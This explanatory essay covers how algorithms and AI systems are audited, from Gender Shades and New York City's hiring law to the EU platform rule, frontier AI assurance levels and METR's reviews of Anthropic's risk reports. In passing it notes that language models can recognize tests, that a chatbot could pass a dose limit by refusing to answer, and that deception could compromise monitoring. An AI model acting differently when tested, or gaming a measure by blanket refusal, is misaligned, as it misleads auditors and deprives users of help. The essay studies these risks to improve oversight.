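In a housing audit, a Black tester and a white tester with similar incomes ask a landlord about the same flat. If the landlord repeatedly tells only the Black testers that it is no longer available, that is evidence of discrimination, even if the landlord's written policy is fair. In a similar study published in 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent about 5,000 invented résumés, with randomly assigned names, to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with white-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent,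 compared with about one for every 15 with Black-sounding names.

*Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 paper by Christian Sandvig and three colleagues, described five designs for auditing internet platforms. Researchers could read a platform's code, survey its users, send it large numbers of automated queries, create simulated users, or recruit real people as testers. Sandvig and his colleagues expected little from reading the code alone, because companies keep it secret and its effects depend on the data that users supply. The other four designs examine what the platform does, and researchers can carry them out without the company's help, although the platform's terms of use may forbid automated queries.

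### The face-analysis studies

Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru's *Gender Shades* (2018) is the best-known outside audit of an AI product. Mökander and colleagues cite this study of gender classification as a sign of inadequate risk management.

Buolamwini and Gebru built a new test set because about 80% or more of the faces in two existing ones had lighter skin. They collected 1,270 photos of members of parliament from three African and three Nordic countries. They labeled each face as male or female, and used a scale from dermatology to label the skin as lighter or darker. In 2017 they ran the photos through commercial gender classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which makes Face++, and calculated the error rate for each combination of sex and skin type.

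They sent the companies the results before publication. In August 2018, Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test with the same photos and added products from Amazon and Kairos. *Actionable Auditing* reported the results in 2019.

| Product | Errors on darker-skinned women, 2017 | 2018 | Errors on lighter-skinned men, 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
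| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

These figures are historical and are not evidence about current products. IBM left the general face recognition business in 2020, and Microsoft announced in 2022 that it would retire its gender classifier.

The researchers tested the classifiers without using any evidence about how they were developed. They found that Microsoft's was wrong about one darker-skinned woman in five, which wasn't apparent from its overall error rate of 6.3%. They also didn't have to rely on the companies' own figures. IBM had tested its new version on a similar set of photos and reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, far below the 17% that Raji and Buolamwini found. Differences in the photos and settings may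 explain part of that gap, but customers who saw only IBM's figure would have had a much better impression of the product.

The three companies in the first audit improved a lot within about a year, while Amazon and Kairos, which were new to the second, had error rates similar to those the three had started with. This suggests that publicity helped, although nobody knows how Amazon and Kairos would have scored in 2017. It also suggests that an outside audit may not lead companies it doesn't name to improve. The first three companies knew what kind of photo the researchers used, so they may have improved more on official portraits than on, say, blurry security camera images.

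### New York City's hiring law

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion. Lam and colleagues applied their criterion audit to this law, which the city has enforced since July 2023. *The argument for holistic AI audits*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website, classifies the bias audit as an outcome audit because it focuses on the software's outputs.

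The auditor calculates each group's impact ratio, its selection rate relative to the most-selected group's, for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. Suppose a tool screens 400 applicants:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| White applicants | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 80 of 200 |
| Total | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 160 of 400 |

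The tool selects 40% of men and 40% of women, so the impact ratio for sex is 1. The ratio for race is also 1. But the tool selects 30% of Black women, compared with 50% of Black men, which gives Black women a ratio of 0.6. Federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below 0.8 as a general sign of discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum.

If the tool gives scores instead of selecting people, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss a gap among the highest scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1, even if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers and all of them are men.

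The law also leaves out age and disability, and it doesn't require the auditor to find out whether people with high scores do the job better or how the tool arrived at equal results. An employer whose tool favors men could add points to women's scores until the ratio reached 1. *The argument for holistic AI audits* points out that the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits adjusting scores by protected characteristics, but that an outcome audit alone might not reveal the adjustment. An auditor who read the scoring code or interviewed the staff could discover it.

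Unlike the face-analysis researchers, these auditors usually depend on the company for data, because they calculate the ratios from records of how employers have used the tool. If an employer's records omit some rejected applicants, the ratios will be wrong. The auditor would have to test the controls over those records to rule this out.

*Null Compliance*, a 2024 paper by Lucas Wright and colleagues, reported that student investigators checked the websites of 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports. Employers without a report were not necessarily breaking the law, because employers decide for themselves whether their software plays a large enough part in decisions to be covered, and outsiders can't check. An employer with a poor ratio has a reason to decide that it isn't covered, since publishing the figure could help someone sue for discrimination. The published audits are therefore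 a poor guide to how fair hiring tools are in general.

The state comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it ineffective. City officials had identified one case of noncompliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's staff identified at least 17 potential cases among the same companies.

### Licensing private regulators by their results

The city's law requires a measurement but no particular result. In *Regulatory Markets*, Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose that governments set the results they want and license private regulators to achieve them, an idea they first published in 2019. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar, and Jack Clark works at Anthropic, which such a system might regulate.

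A government would define an outcome either as a number, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars, or as a principle, such as maintaining public confidence in road safety. Each AI company would have to buy oversight from one of several licensed regulators. The regulators would compete on price and efficiency, and each would have to keep meeting the government's outcome to keep its license. For example, to check a regulator that oversees banks, the government might audit random samples of the banks' transactions for money laundering.

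The private regulators could still use process evidence. In one of Hadfield and Clark's examples, seven regulators oversee face recognition software. Three check whether the training data is demographically representative, three run statistical tests on the software in use, and one asks panels of people to judge test cases. A country that distrusts checks on training data could refuse to license the first three.

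For the health chatbot, a government might decide that at most one dosing answer in 100,000 may exceed the maximum dose. One regulator could test its clients' chatbots every month, and another could inspect its own clients' data reviews. The second regulator would keep its license only if its clients' chatbots gave safe doses when the government tested them.

This may be the proposal's most useful feature for deciding how much to rely on process controls, because a government that measured the results of process-based and test-based regulators in the same way would gradually collect the missing data on how well a good process predicts a low failure rate. However, Hadfield and Clark acknowledge that two or three developers of a particular kind of AI could hardly support a competitive market of regulators, and only a few companies build the most capable models.

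They also warn that private regulators may help their clients cheat if the government doesn't watch them closely. One of their examples is the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which had no formal government oversight and were shielded from liability for their mistakes.

### The FRONTIER Act

In July 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced a bill that would license private verifiers in the United States. The bill draws on a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act, according to *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). The newsletter Policy Gradients traces the idea of private verifiers to Hadfield and Clark. OpenAI has endorsed the bill, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports. In September the bill was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee,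 according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years to hire a licensed verifier. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer adequately reduces *catastrophic risk*. Catastrophic risk is the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight.

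*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner op-ed about an earlier draft of the bill, describes verification as an "independent crash test of the products themselves". Under the July text, verifiers would also do a lot of process review, assessing the developer's written safety framework, governance, risk monitoring and response to detected risks. License applicants would have to submit a plan describing their benchmarks and methods, but the bill doesn't specify how many tests a verifier must run. Later regulations would set the minimum requirements for assessments, and could allow or forbid fewer tests for a well-governed developer.

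Outcomes matter more for the verifier's license. The Commerce Department would have to revoke it if models the verifier had approved did not reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The verifier could keep the license by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. A separate section requires a yearly audit that is mainly process-centered, checking whether a developer follows its own safety framework and assessing its internal controls in detail.

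Under the bill, the developer would choose its own verifier. Policy Gradients expects competition to reward verifiers with good track records, but it also notes that developers will avoid slow or expensive ones, which may include the most thorough. Weil (2026), in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, considers letting developers choose a conflict of interest and would require them to buy liability insurance instead. An insurer that underestimated a risk would lose its own money. By contrast, the bill would let people harmed in a catastrophe sue a verifier only for willful misconduct that caused death or serious physical injury. Hadfield and Clark criticize a similar protection for credit rating agencies. An insurer could still use process evidence, and would have a financial reason to find out whether it predicts losses.

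Virginia has moved more slowly. As introduced, a bill there would have created a state license for verifiers, according to VPAP's *VITA; artificial intelligence, framework, independent verification organizations* (2026). The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* instead orders a study of the idea.

### Gaming the measure

Outcome tests have the advantage of measuring something close to the harm itself, such as wrong doses instead of missing signatures. But if a company must pass an outcome test to sell its product, it has a reason to pass in the easiest way. The chatbot's developer could meet any limit on excessive doses by making the chatbot refuse to name a dose, leaving parents to guess.

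A Chinese standard for generative AI addresses this problem with two limits. As Hadfield and Clark describe it, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse, and at most 5% of those it should answer. With the minimum of 500 questions of each kind, a model could wrongly answer 25 and wrongly refuse 25 and still pass. Developers compile these question banks themselves, so an auditor would want records showing that the questions had stayed out of the training data. Hadfield and Clark note that the standard's effect on the quality and cost of AI systems is still unknown.

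In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize laboratory emissions tests and run their pollution controls fully only during those tests. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. University researchers had noticed the difference by measuring exhaust while driving. This more realistic outcome test exposed the cheating, although investigators needed access to the software to explain it. Many language models can also recognize tests, so auditors have a similar reason to sample answers from live use.

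A test can also miss harm without cheating. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors intend. Even a reliable result applies only to the uses and version the auditor tested, and the auditor needs the developer's change records to know whether that version is still in use.

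### Harms that appear late or have no measure

An employer can calculate selection rates within weeks, but it will never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job. Patients who take slightly too little of a drug on a chatbot's advice may get worse over months, and they and their doctors may not connect the decline with the chatbot.

Counting catastrophes would be an even worse way to judge a verifier. Suppose a verifier approves five models and none of them causes a catastrophe in three years. At 95% confidence, the yearly risk per model could still be as high as about 18%, a level nobody would accept. The Commerce Department would have to judge the verifier by other evidence, such as tests of dangerous abilities and reviews of the developer's safeguards.

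Hadfield and Clark suggest that governments start with a principle when they can't yet set a numerical standard. For biological weapons, a government might license companies that specialize in *red-teaming* (attacking a model to find its weaknesses). A panel of experts would decide whether a company's methods justify high confidence that a model can't help terrorists make dangerous toxins. The panel could not wait for an attack to see whether it was right, so it would have to rely on evidence about the testing company's process, rather than the developer's, by examining how the company chose its testers and designed its tests.

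Hadfield also supports examining developers directly. She is one of Bodkin and colleagues, who proposed comprehension audits.

### Freedom of method and finding the cause

A rule about outcomes lets companies look for better methods. If the law required pharmacists to review all medical training data, a developer would have to pay for the review even if a filter that looks up every dose in the formulary prevented more errors at a lower cost. A limit on wrong doses would let the developer use the filter instead. The government also would not have to rewrite the rule whenever training methods changed.

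This freedom needs limits, because some methods are wrong even when they produce good results. One example is adding points to women's scores. Another would be using stolen patient records to train a chatbot to give accurate doses.

A failed test also seldom shows what to fix. The face-analysis researchers could identify the group that the classifiers got wrong, but the companies had to find the causes. Microsoft said it had expanded and revised its training data. Suppose the chatbot's auditor finds 12 excessive doses in 3,000 answers. The chatbot may have learned wrong doses from a forum, multiplied the right dose by the wrong weight, or received a faulty instruction in its last update. Each fault needs a different remedy. The auditor could narrow the causes by asking the chatbot more questions, but the developer's staff could check the instruction in minutes by reading the change log.

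## Audits that use both kinds of evidence

An auditor who tests the chatbot and also reads the change log can find both the wrong doses and the faulty instruction that caused them. Doing both thoroughly is expensive, so someone has to decide how much of each is enough and whether a good result on one reduces the need for the other. The European Union has written an answer into law for the algorithms of the largest online platforms.

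### The EU's rule for platform audits

The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to hire an independent auditor every year. Many of the duties the auditor checks concern algorithms, such as the *recommender systems* that choose which video a user sees next. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how the auditor must work.

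Much of it comes from financial auditing. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance and must begin by analyzing inherent, control and detection risk for each duty. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaches the duty because of the nature of its service, its users or the duty itself. The other two terms mean roughly what they do in financial auditing. Control risk is the risk that the platform's controls miss a misstatement, and detection risk is the risk that the auditor misses it.

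The regulation has no formula for combining these three risks, and its definitions don't let auditors multiply them as the PCAOB does. A *misstatement* is an error or omission in what the platform tells the auditor or in the testing environment it provides, whereas inherent risk is about breaking the rules. For example, a platform that illegally profiles children for advertising and keeps accurate records of doing so has broken the law without misstating anything. On a literal reading, its control risk could be low, although auditors probably don't read the definition so literally, because the regulation also defines internal controls as measures that ensure compliance.

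For every duty, the auditor must test the platform's controls and carry out *substantive analytical procedures*, which means analyzing information, such as logs, to infer whether the platform complies. The auditor has to run *tests* of compliance, including experiments on the algorithms, only if there is reasonable doubt or the auditor considers tests necessary.

Doubt can come from the auditor's judgment of the controls, from outside warnings, or from events such as a crisis during the audit. The regulation links tests even more closely to the controls when auditors examine how a platform assesses and reduces risks to society. It requires tests of the platform's measures if doubts remain after the auditor has assessed the controls and analyzed the information. An auditor who finds good controls and consistent records can therefore rely on them and finish without running the recommender system.

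The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the binding articles, are less permissive. For applications built on large language models, such as a platform's chat function, one recital says the auditor should assess the controls first and consider their robustness when choosing tests, but should also test the system itself. Another calls for tests only "in certain cases". A third says that methods for auditing algorithmic systems should include tests, for example to reproduce the platform's accuracy figures independently or to test the live system with adversarial inputs.

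Auditors can follow the articles, which are binding, to save money, or the third recital to be cautious. Those who follow only the articles must still have enough reliable evidence for reasonable assurance, so they need some justification for skipping the tests. The regulation doesn't specify how robust controls must be to justify skipping the tests.

The regulation is more demanding about access and sampling. The platform must give the auditor the data, staff and testing environments needed for the audit, whereas under the AI Act an outside assessor can see a model's parameters only as a last resort. The auditor must justify the size of any sample and consider how personalization shows different things to different groups of users.

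The stage at which the auditor takes the sample also matters. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes posts sampled before a platform's moderation from posts sampled after it. The later sample shows what users see, but leaves out everything the platform has removed. The health chatbot's auditor would have the same choice with an output filter. Drafts sampled before the filter would show how often the model gets a dose wrong, and answers sampled after it would show how often a wrong dose reaches a parent.

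A weakness of the regulation is that the auditor bases the audit criteria on the platform's own benchmarks. A platform that meets a benchmark the auditor considers poor can still receive a "positive with comments" result. AstraZeneca's audit had a similar limitation because it assessed the company against its own principles.

### What the auditors did

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compares four public reports from the first round of these audits, which covered roughly August 2023 to June 2024. Ernst & Young (EY) audited YouTube, Facebook and Instagram, and KPMG audited TikTok. The paper examines three duties that involve algorithms.

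| Duty | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let users change how the platform recommends content | Compared recommendations before and after changing the options | Checked that the options were available and easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence that the options worked throughout the period |
| Show no ads based on profiling to users known to be minors | Reported validating how YouTube separates minors from adults, but gave no method or accuracy figure | Accepted the age that users state; Meta showed no ads to users it identified as minors | Gave no opinion on the general duty to protect minors, because of open Commission proceedings |
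| Show no ads targeted with sensitive data, such as health or religion | Found that advertisers cannot select such data | Noted who was responsible for the data under the contract | Tested whether the system blocks ads with forbidden keywords |

For the first duty, YouTube's auditors ran a small behavioral test, while Meta's auditors checked only that a feature existed, so a button that did nothing could have passed. KPMG set itself the hardest task, which was to determine whether TikTok's options had worked during the entire period. It could not assess every change TikTok had made to its recommender systems.

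The methods for the third duty would also miss different failures. A keyword filter can block an ad that names a disease but can't stop an advertiser from reaching the same patients through their viewing habits. YouTube's list of permitted targeting options has the same gap. Recording who is responsible under a contract provides no evidence about which ads people saw.

TikTok received negative conclusions where KPMG admitted its evidence was limited. The other platforms received positive conclusions, although Solarova and colleagues consider the technical difficulties comparable. Under the regulation, a negative conclusion means the auditor has reasonable assurance that the platform did *not* comply. An auditor who can't reach reasonable assurance either way must explain why. If admitting uncertainty leads to a worse result, a platform that chooses and pays its own auditor has a reason to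 avoid a candid one.

Four reports from two firms are too few to establish that candor was the cause. KPMG may simply be stricter than EY, or TikTok may have kept worse records than Google and Meta. The researchers read only the public versions, so the confidential annexes may describe tests they could not see. They acknowledge that they know only what the auditors reported doing, and that their technical background may make them emphasize technical shortcomings. The audits are annual, so practice may differ in later rounds.

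Under the regulation, outside signs of trouble are grounds for doubt, and therefore for testing. The Commission's open investigation of TikTok looks like such a sign, but the auditor gave no opinion, and nobody examined how well TikTok determines its users' ages.

TikTok explains to users why it recommends a video. An earlier study cited by Solarova and colleagues found that, for accounts that had never commented on anything, TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos. An auditor who checked only that the explanation feature was available would have missed these false explanations.

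### Tests with simulated users

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests in which programs pose as users. To check compliance with the ban on profiling minors for ads, an auditor would create one group of accounts posing as users aged 14 to 17 and another posing as users aged 18 to 25. Both groups would have the same mix of genders, countries and interests, such as gaming, beauty and fitness. Each account would first watch videos about its interest to build a history. It would then use the platform for up to an hour a day for 20 days, while the auditor counted the ads related to its interest.

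The researchers would conclude that the platform was profiling minors unless the minors' accounts saw significantly fewer of these ads than the adults' accounts. This rule could wrongly pass or wrongly fail a platform. Suppose 10% of ads would match an account's interest by chance, and 30% of the adults' ads match. If 20% of the minors' ads match, a large test will find a significant difference, and the platform will pass even though it is probably still profiling minors. In a small test with 40 ads per group, 12 matches for adults and 6 for minors would not be a significant difference, so the platform would fail even though the minors saw half as many matching ads.

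Comparing minors with each other would be more informative. The auditor could give half of the 15-year-olds' accounts a history of gaming videos and the other half a history of beauty videos, then play the same new videos on all of them. If the gaming half saw more gaming ads, their viewing history would be the likely reason, because ads chosen to suit the new videos would not explain a difference between the halves.

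Some cases require both kinds of evidence. The ban on targeting ads to minors applies only if the platform is reasonably certain that a user is a minor, and many children claim to be adults. An auditor could create an account that states an age of 18 but behaves like a 13-year-old's, and find that it gets targeted ads. To prove a violation, the auditor would also have to check the platform's records to see whether its software had classified the account as a child's.

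Solarova and colleagues acknowledge that simulated users have practical drawbacks. The auditor has to write and maintain separate programs for each platform, the simulated behavior is cruder than a real teenager's, and other researchers have had trouble replicating such audits. The tests also provide no evidence about a platform's security or governance. Solarova and colleagues therefore want the tests to supplement the existing audits, not replace them.

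### Assurance levels for frontier AI

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four *AI Assurance Levels* for developers of the most capable AI models. Each level describes how much confidence an audit gives and what evidence it needs.

| Level | Time | Evidence about the system | Evidence about the company | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The auditor's own tests, with some safety filters switched on and off | Written statements, documents and interviews with key staff | Gaps between documents and practice |
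| 2, moderate | At least some months | Extensive attacks on the model, and reruns of some of the developer's evaluations | Decision records, samples of training logs, past incidents and interviews in several departments | Problems outside the sample, and sophisticated fraud |
| 3, high | Several years | Full access to all models, and continuous monitoring | Any process, decision or relevant employee | Deception that compromises the monitoring |
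| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs and checks on the hardware | Unannounced inspections by several independent teams | Entirely new ways to evade the checks |

They recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They roughly estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a level 2 audit $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. They considered level 1 achievable right away and expected level 2 to be ready by mid-2026. Levels 3 and 4 still needed research.

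Each level adds evidence of both kinds, so a developer can't reach a higher level by improving governance while running fewer tests. At level 2, the developer's documents make the auditor's work more efficient, but the auditor draws conclusions mainly from direct evidence.

Level 1 includes behavioral tests but provides only limited assurance. Compact's guidance on black box models takes almost the opposite view, that substantive testing can support reasonable assurance and reviews of controls only limited assurance. Much of this disagreement arises because they assess different things. Compact's example concerns one model's outputs, whereas Brundage and colleagues want to judge the safety and security of the whole company, including systems it uses only internally. Testing a public chatbot for three weeks would provide little evidence about those internal systems.

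Evidence about a company's decisions also helps an auditor judge how much to trust the company's other evidence. A level 1 auditor largely has to accept the developer's statements, while a level 2 auditor can discover that the developer reported only its favorable results. The health chatbot's developer might report that 96% of its test answers were correct, while its decision log shows that staff removed the questions about kidney disease after a bad result. The auditor would give the 96% less weight and write new questions about kidney patients. A log showing no such removals would make the 96% more believable, but the result would still cover only the questions in the test.

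### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports arguing that the danger from its models is low, and METR has reviewed several. The first review, by METR (2025), concerned the risk that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 would sabotage people's work in ways that contribute to a catastrophe. METR saw an unredacted draft and agreed that the risk was very low. The following March, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had presented the evidence about Claude Opus 4.6 mostly clearly.

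METR (2026) was more critical in May, after reviewing a section of Anthropic's February report on *automated R&D*, the use of AI to develop better AI. It found that the section did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its sample size and how it framed its questions. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

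These reviews vary in depth. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of its August report and called their work relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

METR had much more access when it examined the August report's section on automated R&D. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR internal training metrics, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with researchers between August 12 and October 29.

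In its public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga reported the same in *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said it was plausible that the true figure was higher. Brinsa reports that METR used figures in the private version to calculate an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's main indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

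The public statement was literally true of that indicator, since 1.97 is less than 2, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.3. The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at two, which the company crosses when it observes or expects progress at twice the earlier rate, plausibly because of AI (Cotra, 2026, *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*). METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it had on July 15 was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thinks the company has already crossed it.

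METR needed the private report and a calculation to find the understatement. Testing the models would not have revealed it, because the statement concerned how fast a company was doing research. According to Brinsa, METR did not ask to try the unreleased models. The case supports examining a developer's records when the criterion is about the developer, but it is not evidence that records can show how a model behaves.

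Even with this access, METR could not measure precisely how much Anthropic's progress had accelerated. Most of its team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or three times. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. An auditor with only the staff's impressions would have estimated the company's overall progress very poorly.

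Readers can check little of this themselves. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. METR could say where a redaction affected its conclusions, but not what had been removed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, welcomes METR's access but supports a call for Congress to subpoena Anthropic.

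### Three ways to combine the evidence

An audit can combine evidence about controls with behavioral tests in three main ways.

| Design | Close example | When the auditor tests the system | What clean controls change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls first, tests on doubt | The minimum under the EU's platform rule | If the auditor has doubts or considers tests necessary | They can remove the tests |
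| Both always | Nuclear software in Britain | Every time | They don't remove the tests |
| Controls only direct the tests | An auditor who uses data-review records to choose dosing questions | Every time | They change which questions the auditor asks, but not how many |

Financial auditing falls between the first two, because auditors always do some substantive work but do less of it when the controls are effective.

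In an invented example of the EU's approach, auditors review developers' controls first and test only the chatbots that raise doubts. Of 1,000 health chatbots, 100 give an excessive dose once in 1,000 answers and the other 900 never do. The review raises doubts about 40 of the faulty chatbots and 90 of the good ones. Auditors ask each of these 130 chatbots 2,995 questions, which takes a pharmacist about 50 hours per chatbot and catches 95% of the faulty ones tested. The testing takes about 6,500 hours, instead of 50,000 for all 1,000 chatbots, but the audit misses about 62 of the 100 faulty ones.

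| | Controls first | Both always |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots tested | 130 | 1,000 |
| Pharmacist's time | 6,500 hours | 50,000 hours |
| Faulty chatbots caught | 38 | 95 |
| Share of passing chatbots that are faulty | 6.4% | 0.6% |

Testing chatbots only when there is doubt about them takes about 170 hours for each faulty one caught, compared with about 530 hours for testing every chatbot. A regulator with a small budget might reasonably prefer it. It is a worse choice for a parent who relies on one chatbot's certificate, because the audit only reduces the chance that the chatbot is faulty from 10% to 6.4%.

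To get below 5%, the review of controls would have to raise doubts about at least 56 of the 100 faulty chatbots. Nobody has measured this share for AI systems, and it can't be calculated from the four platform reports because Solarova and colleagues had no independent measurements of which platforms complied.

**Controls that direct the tests.** An auditor who always asks 2,995 questions can still use the records to decide what to ask about. Suppose a faulty chatbot makes errors on only one kind of question, which makes up a fifth of what users ask, and it gets 0.5% of those questions wrong. If the auditor asks each kind of question as often as users do, 599 questions will be of that kind, and the auditor will have about a 5% chance of missing the fault.

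Suppose the pharmacists' records suggest that children's doses are the weak point, so the auditor devotes half of the questions to them. If the records are right, the chance of missing the fault falls to less than 0.1%. But if the errors are in questions about drug interactions, which are just as common, the auditor will ask only roughly 374 of those, and the chance of missing the fault rises to 15%. Shifting the questions reduces the average chance of a miss only if the records identify the right group at least 68% of the time. An auditor who trusts the records less should shift fewer questions.

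An auditor who was certain that any errors were in children's doses could ask just 598 questions, all about children. This would be controls reliance, rather than using the records only to direct the tests, and would require evidence that the records can rule out errors everywhere else.

**Random tests of systems with clean controls.** Auditors could improve the controls-first design by also testing a random tenth of the chatbots whose controls raised no doubts. In the example, this would add 87 tests and 4,350 hours, and auditors could expect to find five or six faulty chatbots. Their estimate of how often chatbots with clean controls are faulty would be rough after one year but much better after several. Random testing would also mean that a developer with good records could never be sure of avoiding a test.
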